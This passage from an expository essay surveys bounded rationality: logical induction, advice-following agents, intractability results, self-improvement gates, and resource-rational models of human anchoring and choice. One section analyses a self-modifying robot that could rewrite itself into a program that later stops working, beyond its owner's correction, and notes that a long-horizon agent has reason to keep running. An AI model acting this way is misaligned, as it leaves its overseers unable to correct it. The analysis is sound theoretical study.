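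Suppose the reasoner forever charges 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if "1 + 1 = 2" is true. Once the theorem is proved, a trader who buys one ticket a day makes a sure profit of 50 cents on each new ticket, so the total profit grows without limit. If the reasoner instead corrects the price after 1,000 days, the trader makes at most $500, and the reasoner can still be a logical inductor.

The logical induction standard resembles relative efficiency, with all polynomial-time traders as the observers. But a logical inductor can spend an arbitrarily long time making errors that a trader could predict, provided no trader's profits from them grow without limit.

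The standard is demanding in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities converge to consistent values, and that it learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a simple program produces a new theorem every day, and the proofs soon become so long that finding one takes a century. A logical inductor eventually gives each new theorem a probability close to 1 on the day it appears. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, it also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to any particular one being a 7.

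The standard guarantees nothing by any particular date. Changing a reasoner's probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the standard, so it could give every statement a probability of 50% for its first billion days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which the statement's probability will stay above, say, 99%. Such a program would provide a general test of whether a statement is provable, and no such test exists.

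"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one big trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing, so that its total gains stay below one dollar forever. But the hundredth trader has so little weight that the proof only limits its winnings to $8 \times 10^{30}$ dollars on a budget of one dollar.

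Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm doesn't use its resources efficiently or decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for particular tasks.

### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer propose a related standard for decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and sees only that option's reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, simple programs that each recommend an option and estimate its reward.

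The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its reward estimates can't be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must have good reason to ignore it. That requires taking the actions the hypothesis recommends in enough tests to show that the rewards fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

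Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of 0.6. That prediction is always correct, so the agent can't go on expecting less than 0.6. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high either, it has to earn 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the sure option almost every time. If the sure option paid 0.4, similar reasoning would lead it to take the bet, which pays 0.5 on average.

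Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a case in which perfect rationality leads to a contradiction. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option, and nothing otherwise. An agent that could work out every consequence of its own program would know its choice in advance and then prefer the other option. An agent that meets their standard learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. It loses nothing by doing so, because the second option never pays an agent that chooses it.

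They prove that a computer can meet the standard. In their method, hypotheses bid for control of each decision. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, which lets it bid again later.

This can take a very long time. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example schedule, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option worth 0.5, the tenth recommends one worth 0.9, both promise exactly those amounts, and the others promise nothing. The tenth hypothesis needs more than 0.5 to outbid the first, and it takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds to save that much. At a billion decisions a second, the agent would earn 0.5 instead of 0.9 for 92,000 years, though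 its average reward would still approach 0.9. Another schedule might be quicker, but the standard doesn't limit how long this can take.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any problem it might face. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that has to consider every hypothesis a computer can run within a certain time limit must exceed that limit itself, though it needs to do so only slightly.

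Their standard also requires the highest immediate reward from each decision, regardless of the effect on later choices. The delivery robot with the dragging brake makes 48 deliveries on a normal day and none on a day spent on repairs. If its reward is the number of deliveries it makes that day, it could meet the standard without ever repairing the brake.

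## Why the best use of limited resources is hard to find

Every machine has a bounded-optimal program, but there are far too many programs to find it by testing them one by one. Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for their mail sorter because they considered no program more complicated than a sequence of networks. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, argues that designing the best agent for any reasonably complex job is itself intractable.

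Das still prefers bounded optimality to the alternatives, because the designer has to solve a hard problem only once, while a perfectly rational agent has to solve a new one at every decision. But the designer's problem still has to be solved. Das imagines an agent called Mary who has to make 100 yes-or-no predictions. She earns a point for each correct one and learns the right answer after each one. Ideally she would revise a full set of probabilities after every answer, but that takes too much computation. She could instead store all the examples and fit a new model each time, or make a small adjustment to her old model, which needs little computation. No method is clearly best for every subject she might have to predict, even if her designer knows exactly what computer she runs on.

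A general agent also has to share its memory and computing time among many jobs. Das points out that the best general agent may not be the best agent for any single job on the same hardware. Someone who only watched it book flights would see losses that a dedicated booking program avoids, and might wrongly conclude that the agent was wasting resources.

Das recommends using the best known program in practice and testing it on realistic problems. An agent built this way is efficient relative to people who know the same programs, but a much better program may exist that nobody has thought of.

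### Leaving the work to evolution

Psychologists face the same problem when they try to explain how people decide well with slow brains. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three popular answers in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. Resource rationality treats human thinking as the best use of a limited brain. On the adaptive toolbox theory, people rely on simple rules of thumb, each suited to a certain kind of situation. Massive modularity describes the mind as a large collection of specialized parts, each ignoring most of the available information.

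All three theories make each decision easy by assuming that the person already has a good method for making it. When critics ask where these methods came from, the usual answer is evolution, so Rich and colleagues ask how hard it would be for evolution to produce them.

They describe the task as follows. An organism may face any situation $s$ in a set $S$. Its senses turn the situation into a representation $p(s)$, and its mind, $C$, uses this representation to choose actions. A function $m$ scores the actions from 0 to 1 according to how well they suit the situation. Evolution has to find a mind of the required type such that

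$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \ge v_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cost}(C) \le d_{\max}.$$

The organism's actions must be good enough on average, and its mind must not use too many resources. Each type allows different minds. A toolbox may use only a few of the cues in each representation. A modular mind can use more cues in total, but it may have at most a third as many modules as there are situations. Without this limit, evolution could supply a separate module for every situation, and the mind would just be a huge table of answers.

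Suppose an animal can observe 100 yes-or-no cues, and its rule for choosing actions may use 20 of them. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to pick the 20. Doubling both numbers, to 200 cues and a rule that may use 40, raises this to about $2 \times 10^{42}$. Even if Drexler's cube could test one choice per operation, it would need more than six million billion years to try every choice in the larger case.

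Rich and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture, that every general method for this task is slow. Counting the options, as before, shows only that one crude method is slow. Their proof connects the task to a puzzle already known to be hard. In one version of the puzzle, a teacher has 30 children and a list of trios who are willing to work together, and has to divide the class into ten trios from the list. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a problem of finding a good enough mind. A fast general method for evolving toolboxes, modular minds or resource-rational minds would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly too. The conjecture is that no fast method solves such puzzles, and if it is true, evolution has no fast general method for producing these minds.

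A perfectly rational mind is easy to evolve in the sense that evolution has hardly anything to adapt, since one short program for calculating expected utilities would work in any environment. But an organism running that program could take longer than its lifetime to make a single decision. A designer can therefore easily write a program that is far too slow, but may be unable to find a fast one that performs well.

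The proof doesn't require evolution to reach perfection, since the threshold $v_{\min}$ can be low. It also covers random mutation, because random search faces essentially the same limits as other kinds of computation. And it takes the organism's senses as given, which makes the problem easier than the one evolution actually faced.

However, the theorem is about a method that works in every possible environment, while life on Earth had to adapt to only one. If the threshold is low enough in a particular environment, almost any mind will meet it. Rich and colleagues accept that our world may be "friendly", meaning that organisms mostly face problems they can solve, though they say that this isn't yet an explanation. People evidently decide well enough to survive, but the theorem undermines the further claim that evolution must have made their methods close to the best possible. Supporting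 that claim would require showing that the best methods were easy to find in the environments where people evolved.

Developers who train an AI on examples leave the search to a learning algorithm instead. In 2024, a group of researchers announced a proof, called the Ingenia theorem, that no tractable method can produce human-like AI this way. In the theorem, the learner is given examples of situations and behavior and only has to find a program of limited length that does slightly better than chance. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof. One difficulty is that the theorem's definition allows the examples to come from any source. Some sources, such as a good encryption system, produce patterns that no practical learner could find. Human behavior is much more regular, and programs trained on human writing already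 predict it far better than chance.

### Behaving as if optimal

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have defended theories of optimal thinking in another way. They point out that a bird's wing comes close to the best aerodynamic design, although the bird knows nothing about aerodynamics. People might likewise behave as if they had calculated the best action without doing the calculation, in which case it wouldn't matter that the calculation is intractable.

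Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, consider five things "as if" could mean and conclude that none of them avoids the problem. One is that the brain reaches the answer through a physical process instead of a computation. Neither theory nor experiment has supported the claim by some researchers that soap bubbles solve a hard problem this way, finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. It also doesn't help if the process is unconscious or takes place in a network of neurons, because a proof of intractability covers every kind of procedure.

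Evolution or learning could also have worked out answers in advance for a few recurring situations, but not for every situation people face. For example, people can understand sentences that nobody has said before. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ strings of ten words, and even if only one in a billion made sense, a brain couldn't store an answer for each.

Alternatively, people may use a quick rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer. They would then be solving a different problem from the one in the theory, with different answers in some cases. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, explain why there must be infinitely many such cases. If a fast rule made only 50 mistakes in total, adding a list of 50 corrections would give a fast method that is always right, which is impossible for an intractable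 problem. The same argument applies to any finite number of mistakes. The mistakes could still be too rare to matter, since a rule that fails once in every trillion cases also makes infinitely many.

Finally, "as if" could mean that people get close to the best answer. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a close answer can be worth nearly as much as the best one, resemble it, or have a high probability of being the best one. These can differ: a diagnosis might be nearly as probable as the best one but name a completely different disease. For many models of human reasoning, getting close in any of these ways is also intractable. In some, even finding an explanation that is guaranteed to have a nonzero probability is hard.

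They think a sixth reading does work, in which a problem may be intractable in general but easy in the cases people normally meet. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of customers is a famously hard problem, but it is easy if all the customers live along one road. A driver who serves only those customers behaves exactly as if they could find the best route through any set of customers, but may start to make mistakes if new customers move in on other roads.

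On this reading, anyone who says that an AI will act as if it were optimal has to say in which situations. Studying the AI in familiar situations isn't enough to predict its behavior in strange ones.

### How far approximation and faster machines can go

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to people who use complexity theory to argue that AI can never be much more capable than humans. One of them, Ramez Naam, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind by copying itself.

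Gwern mainly objects that hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Most real cases are easier, and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which would add less than five kilometers to a 10,000-kilometer journey.

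An agent can also change the problem it faces. A warehouse robot that struggles to work out where it is will do much better if somebody puts barcodes on the floor. An intelligent agent can make changes like this itself, so it may be able to make its environment easier to operate in.

The essay adds that complexity theory ignores differences in machine speed, which can be enormous. But when the work grows exponentially, as it does with the number of moves an agent plans ahead, a much faster machine can handle only slightly larger problems.

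But a small advantage can have a large effect. Gwern estimates that the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player ever, about 94% of the time, based on their ratings. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that intractability will keep AI near the human level, but they give less support to the idea that a capable AI will waste nothing. Gwern concedes that gaining the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous computation, and suggests that a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals.

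Good approximations aren't always available either. If our house buyer ignores the evidence and buys the plain house, she gets at least 75% of what she could have had, since it is worth 60 to her and the house on the slope is worth at most 80. Liu proves that no fast, deterministic procedure can guarantee her even slightly more than 75% after every possible report on the foundations, if it has to work for every way of producing the reports. To guarantee more, she would have to interpret the report, and some reports are too hard to interpret.

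Even an approximately optimal policy can also be hard to find when the policy has to work well under several models of the world. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know which of a few traffic models is right, and its owner wants to keep total delay low even under the worst of them. Each day's delay counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the previous day's. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case total delay is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for any $\varepsilon$ below $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is about 3.6. If each day's delay is at most 1, the total can never exceed 10, so even a very rough approximation can be hard to find. This is true even when it is easy to calculate how well any given policy performs.

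Other recent results apply only to exact optimality. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether an agent with limited memory, which can't fully observe its surroundings, has any policy that reaches a given score within a fixed number of steps. With one known environment, this problem is NP-complete. When the policy must reach the score in every one of several possible environments, the problem belongs to a class that is at least as hard and probably harder. But an agent might easily find a policy that scores 99 even when it is intractable to find out whether any policy scores 100.

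### Telling waste from an unavoidable loss

Hardness results show that some shortfall from the best use of resources will remain, but not how much of it is waste. If a delivery company's routes are 2% longer than the shortest possible ones, the extra fuel is waste only if it costs more than finding shorter routes would.

It is also hard for the agent to tell whether a shortfall is waste. In route planning, researchers can prove that no tour is shorter than a certain length, which is how they know that the world tour is so close to the best. A company with such a limit on its possible savings can tell when further searching isn't worthwhile. The designer of a general agent usually has no such limit, since, as Das notes, it may be hard to prove that a program is optimal even after finding it. There may be a change that takes few resources and would double the agent's performance, but that nobody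 has reason to look for, while a search that seems promising may use more resources than any improvement would be worth.

For some simple agents, theorists can separate the loss caused by limited resources from the loss caused by poor design. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) do this for memory in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*. In a small version of their example, a robot starts at a known stop on a circular route with 16 stops and moves at random. At each step it has to name its current stop, and it scores 1 if it is right. Its sensor gives its exact position 20% of the time and otherwise gives only how far it has just moved, so the robot needs to remember where it was before.

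A robot with four bits of memory can store any of the 16 stops, and it always gets the right answer. With three bits, it can distinguish only eight. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a perfect score is 10, and Kutay and colleagues' formula gives the smallest possible loss with three bits as

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.9}\left(1 - \frac{2^3}{16}\right) = 3.6.$$

A three-bit robot can provably score 6.4, and none can score higher. If another three-bit robot scores 5, limited memory accounts for 3.6 points of its 5-point loss and poor design for the other 1.4. Those 1.4 points are waste if installing a better program is worth the effort.

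Kutay and colleagues also developed a general method for deciding what a limited memory should store. It outperformed earlier methods with the same amount of memory across 11 standard test problems, so the earlier methods had not been making the best use of the memory they had.

### Can an agent improve itself to the optimum?

Omohundro expects a self-improving agent to find losses like these and remove them. To do so, the agent has to recognize improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study an agent that proposes changes to its own program and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change. They prove that a gate that always reaches a decision can't accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, someone could write a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails at its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds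 if the gate rejects it. They also rule out a gate that makes random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each proposal.

This result concerns judging every possible program, and few real proposals are designed to contradict the gate that judges them. A cautious agent could also change itself only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. Moser and colleagues show that such an agent never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones. The theorem doesn't establish how much the missed improvements are worth.

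Most real systems test each change for a limited time instead. Even if the gate is always right about the test score, the score can be misleading. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 tasks in a test but takes too long on each, so it scores 0. Its first update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. The gate accepts the update as an improvement because the score rises to 1, though the agent can now solve only 19 tasks. After ten updates like this, the agent scores 10 and can solve only those 10 tasks, half as many as it could at the start. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss.

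An agent that learns from data can also go wrong by making its models too flexible. A complicated enough curve will pass exactly through 20 measurements but may still predict the next one badly. Learning theory can guarantee that a learner will probably do almost as well as the best model it is allowed to use, wherever the data come from. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models it could ever switch to. The limit is needed even if the agent accepts a nearly best model, because the guarantee is already approximate.

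### When an imperfect agent rewrites itself

A perfectly rational agent doesn't have these problems. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to modify itself does such an agent no harm, as long as it foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They consider four imperfections:

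- The agent doesn't always choose the best action.
- Its utility function is slightly different from the one its designers intended.
- Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong.
- It gives the future less weight than it should.

Only imperfect choice can make the agent get steadily worse through self-modification. With any of the other three flaws, the agent still makes the best choice according to its goals and beliefs, so it never switches to a program it expects to do worse. It may lose a lot because those goals or beliefs are mistaken, but being able to modify itself doesn't increase the most it can lose.

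To see how imperfect choice can do so much damage, suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each perfect day, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The most it can earn from any day onwards is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Suppose the robot is also nearly rational, always picking a plan whose value is within 0.1 of the best plan's. That margin is 1% of the maximum.

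The robot now considers replacing its program with one that works perfectly for 44 days and then does nothing forever. Today, it values everything after day 44 at only $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$. This loss is within its margin of error, so it might make the change and, from day 45 on, lose everything it could have earned.

More generally, let $\gamma$ be the weight of each day compared with the one before, and $\varepsilon$ the robot's margin of error. Tětek and colleagues prove that by day $t$, self-modification can reduce the value the robot expects from then on by at most

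$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

They also show that an agent can lose almost this much. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limits are as follows.

| Day | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

If the robot couldn't modify itself and its program stayed within 0.1 of the best in every situation, it would never be on course to lose more than 0.1. Errors in its beliefs can do more harm at first. If the robot always chose perfectly but its probabilities could be off by one percentage point, Tětek and colleagues' limit on its loss would be about 1.65, but this limit would be the same on day 45 as on day 1.

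These are worst cases. The robot in the example might just as easily have chosen a program that kept working, and most of its possible mistakes would do less damage. In the model, the robot can also rewrite any part of its program at any time, and its owner cannot step in and correct it. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that understood its own unreliability would be more reluctant to change itself.

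The danger also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the robot's margin of error is still 1% of the maximum but each day counts for half as much as the one before, it could lose everything from day 8 onward. If each day counts for 0.99 times as much, that loss can't begin before day 460. A long-horizon goal therefore gives an agent some protection, but the agent also has reason to keep running, and perhaps to keep rewriting itself, for much longer than 460 days.

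## How well human thinking uses its limited resources

Rich and colleagues' proof implies that evolution had no fast general method for producing good decision-makers, but it doesn't show how good people's methods are. Psychologists have tried to measure this by calculating the best strategy a limited brain could use on a task and comparing it with what people do. People got about 86% of the best possible score on a planning task and at most 88% on a gambling task. Researchers disagree about how much these figures mean, because the best strategy depends on assumptions about the brain that are hard to check.

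### Resource-rational analysis

Resource rationality applies bounded optimality to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the best mind for a given brain as the one that would get the most utility over a lifetime. Nobody can calculate this, so they consider each decision separately and subtract from its utility the value of the time and attention it takes from other decisions.

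Let $B$ be the brain, $H_B$ the set of strategies it can carry out, $E$ the environment, and $s_0$ what the person observes and believes at the start. The best strategy is then

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid h, s_0, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost} \mid h, s_0, E, B\big] \Big).$$

Suppose a shopper wants a kettle. Comparing prices takes five minutes and gets her a kettle worth 20 points, while reading reviews takes an hour and gets her one worth 24. If an hour of her time is worth 6 points, comparing prices nets 19.5 and reading reviews nets 18, so she should compare prices. If an hour is worth only 3 points, reading reviews is better, netting 21 rather than 19.75.

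A person doesn't have to work out the best strategy herself. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good strategy for most of the decisions people face, a claim that Rich and colleagues question. Lieder and Griffiths also relax the standard, asking only for the strategy that does best on average across the environments a person might be in, given her experience. Because evolution and learning have limits too, they don't expect people to meet even this standard perfectly.

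To build a model of some human ability, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. Describe the problem the mind is solving and the ideal solution.
2. Assume a set of basic mental operations, what each one costs, and what accuracy is worth.
3. Work out which procedure gives the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they don't match, revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind and start again.

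The researcher can stop when the predictions are good enough or when the assumptions are realistic enough. Only the second rule can leave a gap between what people do and the best strategy.

### Stopping before the estimate is right

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just considered, called the anchor, and don't adjust far enough.

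In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder (2017) asks whether people could make the best use of limited time by stopping early when they adjust an estimate. In the model, a person repeatedly considers a small random change to her current estimate. She accepts the change if the new value seems more probable, and accepts it half the time if the new value seems half as probable. After enough steps her starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time, and the improvements get smaller.

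For example, suppose someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest starts from 100°C, which is about 30 degrees too high. Each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining bias on average, and is worth the effort only if it gains at least one degree of accuracy. She makes the eleventh adjustment, which gains 1.05 degrees, but not the twelfth, which would gain only 0.94, so her final estimate is still 9.4 degrees too high. If each adjustment took twice the effort, she would stop after four and be almost 20 degrees too high. A friend who knew her starting point could predict the direction of her error, so she isn't efficient relative to that friend, but she may not be wasting any effort.

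The resource-rational account of anchoring and adjustment predicts that people will adjust their initial guesses less when delays are heavily penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested both predictions online. Participants saw a timetable and ten past departure times, then predicted when a passenger's bus would leave. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither.

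In the first experiment, 24 people (after exclusions) came up with their own starting guess. In the second, 43 people first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The table gives the average estimated adjustment, as a percentage of the distance from the starting point to the actual departure time.

| Penalties | Own starting guess | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
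| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time and errors | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both predictions held in both experiments. The supplied anchor itself also affected people's estimates of the delay, which averaged 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 after an early one.

The experiments show that effort moved in the right direction, but not how far people fell short of the best they could do. The table does not establish a shortfall of 40 to 80%, because the actual departure times were random draws that nobody could have predicted exactly. If delays are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, the best guess is 10, which is too high when the delay is short and too low when it is long. Even an ideal predictor would therefore appear to have adjusted too little.

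Some results suggest that people weren't simply maximizing points. When only time carried a penalty, the best policy was to click anywhere immediately, yet people still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way toward the right answer. With no penalties, they got 100 points whatever they did, but they still made an effort. Perhaps they liked being right, and this could have mattered more to them than points, since 100 points were worth only one cent in the first experiment. Lieder and colleagues used only two levels of each penalty, so they can't rule out that people just switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

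More recent evidence casts doubt on the adjustment process itself. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, published by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues in December 2025, reports four studies with 898 people in total. If people adjust step by step, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the anchor, but the studies couldn't confirm this. In the two studies that allowed faster answers, through a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared. The model they tested allows adjustment in only one direction, while Lieder's allows it in both, but time should matter under either model. Röseler and colleagues still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising approach. For now, it seems that people put in more effort when accuracy is rewarded, but the explanation of anchoring as well-timed stopping is in doubt.

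### Deciding from one sample

Suppose one button pays a dollar 70% of the time and another pays a dollar 30% of the time. Someone who knows this should always press the better button. People often press it only about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching. This earns an average of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 cents per press instead of 70, or 83% of what they could get, counting only payoffs.

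"One and Done", a 2014 paper by Ed Vul and colleagues, suggests that picking each button about as often as it gives a reward could be a good use of time. A person will do this if she imagines one outcome of her choice and acts on it. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Vul and colleagues calculated that a single mental simulation maximizes a person's rewards per unit of time if acting takes at most three times as long as simulating.

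Suppose that pressing one of the two buttons takes three seconds and each simulation takes one. A person who runs one simulation before each press earns an average of 58 cents every four seconds, or 14.5 cents a second. If she runs three and follows the majority, she picks the better button 78% of the time and earns 61 cents per press, but each decision takes six seconds, so she earns only 10.2 cents a second. Running one simulation is therefore the better strategy, even though it earns 12 cents less per press than always choosing the better button.

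This holds only if she has something else to do with the time. If she gets exactly 100 presses and has nothing to do afterwards, she gains nothing by saving two seconds on each, and she should think for longer. The theory also predicts that people will run more simulations as the stakes rise, and experiments have found that people shift from matching toward always pressing the better button when the payoffs grow. That supports the direction of the effect, but not the claim that people take the best number of samples. Other habits, such as looking for a pattern in the payoffs, could also produce matching.

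When someone runs only a few simulations, it also matters which outcomes she imagines. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, argues that she should imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen. If outcome $o$ has probability $p(o)$ and utility $u(o)$, and $\bar{u}$ is the average utility of her past experiences, she should simulate it with a frequency proportional to

$$p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar{u}|.$$

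If an investment has a one in a thousand chance of losing 1,000 points and otherwise gains 10, and $\bar{u}$ is zero, the formula gives the loss a weight of 1 and the gain a weight of 9.99. The loss should therefore come up in 9% of the investor's simulations instead of 0.1%. In ten simulations she then has a 61% chance of noticing the danger, compared with 1% if she imagined each outcome as often as it occurs. She should correct for the exaggeration afterwards, but with so few simulations some of it will remain. In Lieder's data, the more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency. A newspaper reader who thinks terrorism is far more common than it is may be making this error.

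### Comparing people with the best strategy

To measure a shortfall, researchers need a task in which they can calculate the best strategy and see what people are thinking about. One method is to hide information and make people look it up. In a task that Lieder describes, people choose between seven bets whose payoffs depend on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. The payoffs are hidden, and people can reveal them one at a time. In one version, each look costs the equivalent of one cent and the highest payoff is 25 cents.

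A computer program then searches for the best strategy, subtracting a penalty from the payoff for each look. When one color is much more likely than the others and the stakes are low, the best strategy it found is to check only the payoffs for that color and take the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. This is Simon's satisficing, with the threshold for an acceptable payoff calculated in advance. People used this strategy very often in the situations where it was best, and the program correctly predicted the most common strategy in each of four environments.

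On average, though, their choices were at most 88% as good as they could have been after counting the cost of looking. The true figure could be lower, because there may be a better strategy that the program didn't find.

In 2018, Fred Callaway and colleagues made a similar comparison for planning. Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, but agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Both figures can be right if many of the departures from it did little harm, as in the earlier example of an agent that loses only 5% by splitting its time equally between planning and checking. The model also correctly predicted that people would plan differently in different environments, and would settle for less as they gathered more information.

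Whether the missing 14% is waste depends on what it would take to remove it. The researchers used a computer to find the best strategy, and a participant who tried to work it out in her head could easily lose more from the extra thinking than she gained from the better strategy. But practice closes some of the gap. In three experiments that Lieder summarizes, people who began by thinking too little or too much learned to correct this, and people got better at matching their strategy to the problem. Lieder and Griffiths have also begun building computer tutors that teach people better strategies. If a short lesson raises someone's score on a task she will do for years, the part of the gap it closes was waste.

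### Fitting the costs to the behavior

Comparing kettle prices is optimal for the shopper if her time is worth more than about 4.4 points an hour, and reading the reviews is optimal if it is worth less. A researcher who doesn't know what the shopper's time is worth can assume whichever value makes her choice optimal, and so conclude that she is resource-rational whatever she does.

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev raises this problem in a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article. He argues that for most laboratory tasks, a researcher who keeps trying different limits and mental operations will eventually find a combination that makes people look nearly rational. For instance, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. They might be deciding perfectly with a distorted sense of probability, or deciding badly with a more accurate one, and their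 choices alone may not show which. Rahnev thinks claims about rationality need models whose assumptions are all fixed in advance, and few studies use them.

Rahnev adds that people fall short even on the simplest tasks psychologists can devise. Lieder and Griffiths discuss one of these, in which people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. Answering faster lets them make more judgments, but they also make more mistakes. Researchers have calculated when a person should stop watching to earn the most points per second, and people typically watch for too long. If people are suboptimal here, Rahnev sees no reason to expect better in the far more complicated world outside the laboratory.

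The best strategy for real life may also be impossible to identify. To apply Lieder and Griffiths's standard strictly, a researcher would have to describe every environment that has shaped a person, including those that shaped her ancestors' brains. Rahnev still sees some use for the method. He points out that people sprint 60 meters but jog 1,000, so they clearly adapt to their limits, and measuring how fast muscles tire would help explain their pace. But a jogger is unlikely to run at exactly the best speed.

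In another commentary, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that models of memory, attention and language each assume a different kind of limit, which invites "just-so" stories. They propose using one kind of limit for everything, the amount of information a system can carry. This would give researchers much less freedom to choose a convenient limit after seeing the data.

In the same issue, Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume optimality to find good models, and don't claim that people are optimal. They agree with Rahnev that the method's successes can't prove that people are resource-rational. They reject the idea of a single kind of limit, because running out of time is different from running out of memory. In their view, the method already guards against just-so stories by requiring researchers to measure the limits they assume or test them on new data.

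The shopper example shows how such a test could work. Suppose that ten hours of research before buying a car would get her one worth 400 points more. If she reads kettle reviews, her time must be worth less than 4.4 points an hour, so she should also research the car, which would gain her 40 points an hour. If she doesn't, no single value for her time can explain both choices. Lieder and colleagues did something similar when they changed the penalties in the bus experiments. But Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers often have to estimate mental limits from the same kind of behavior they want to explain, and that this makes the models hard to refute in practice.

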